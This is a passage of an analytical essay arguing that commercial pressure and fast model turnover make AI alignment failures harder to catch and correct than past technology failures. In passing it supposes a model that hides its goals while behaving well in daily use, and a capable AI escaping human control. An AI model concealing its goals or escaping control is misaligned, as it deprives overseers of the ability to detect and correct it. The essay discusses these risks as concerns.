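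Outside pressure can correct faults that people see, as when complaints made OpenAI withdraw its flattering update within days. But a model that hid its goals might behave well in everyday use and give customers nothing to complain about. A commenter on *Want to win the AGI race solve alignment* describes the view that governments, the media and the public will make it practically impossible to release a very powerful, unaligned model. That may not hold if they can't tell that the model is unaligned.

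Alignment techniques can also change much faster than browsers or routing equipment. The OECD reports that the number of developers at the "economic frontier", which it defines by model quality and price, rose from two to eight in three years, and that they typically stay there for only a few months. This rapid change makes lock-in less likely, because a company can change its methods when it trains its next model. But it also makes delay more damaging commercially, since a safeguard that held up a release by three months could use up most of the model's time at the frontier.

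Holding back AI may also be harder for companies than abandoning some earlier technologies was for governments. Maas says restraint was easier when development took a long time, the payoff was uncertain and developers had nothing profitable to sell along the way. AI companies can sell each new model while they work on a more powerful one.

Developers had time to correct most of the earlier failures. Google could fix Android's memory errors as people found them, and websites could add encryption after years without it. If a very capable AI system escaped human control, its developers might not get a chance to correct the failure. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities Risks and Safeguards* says that experts disagree widely about how likely such an escape is, and that current systems may show early signs of the behaviour it would require but are not yet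 very good at it. It also says that agents leave people less opportunity to intervene before a failure does harm.

HTTPS and Rust both spread after years of surveillance or attacks had exposed the weaknesses of the older designs. AI developers could not rely on learning this way if a failure were irreversible.
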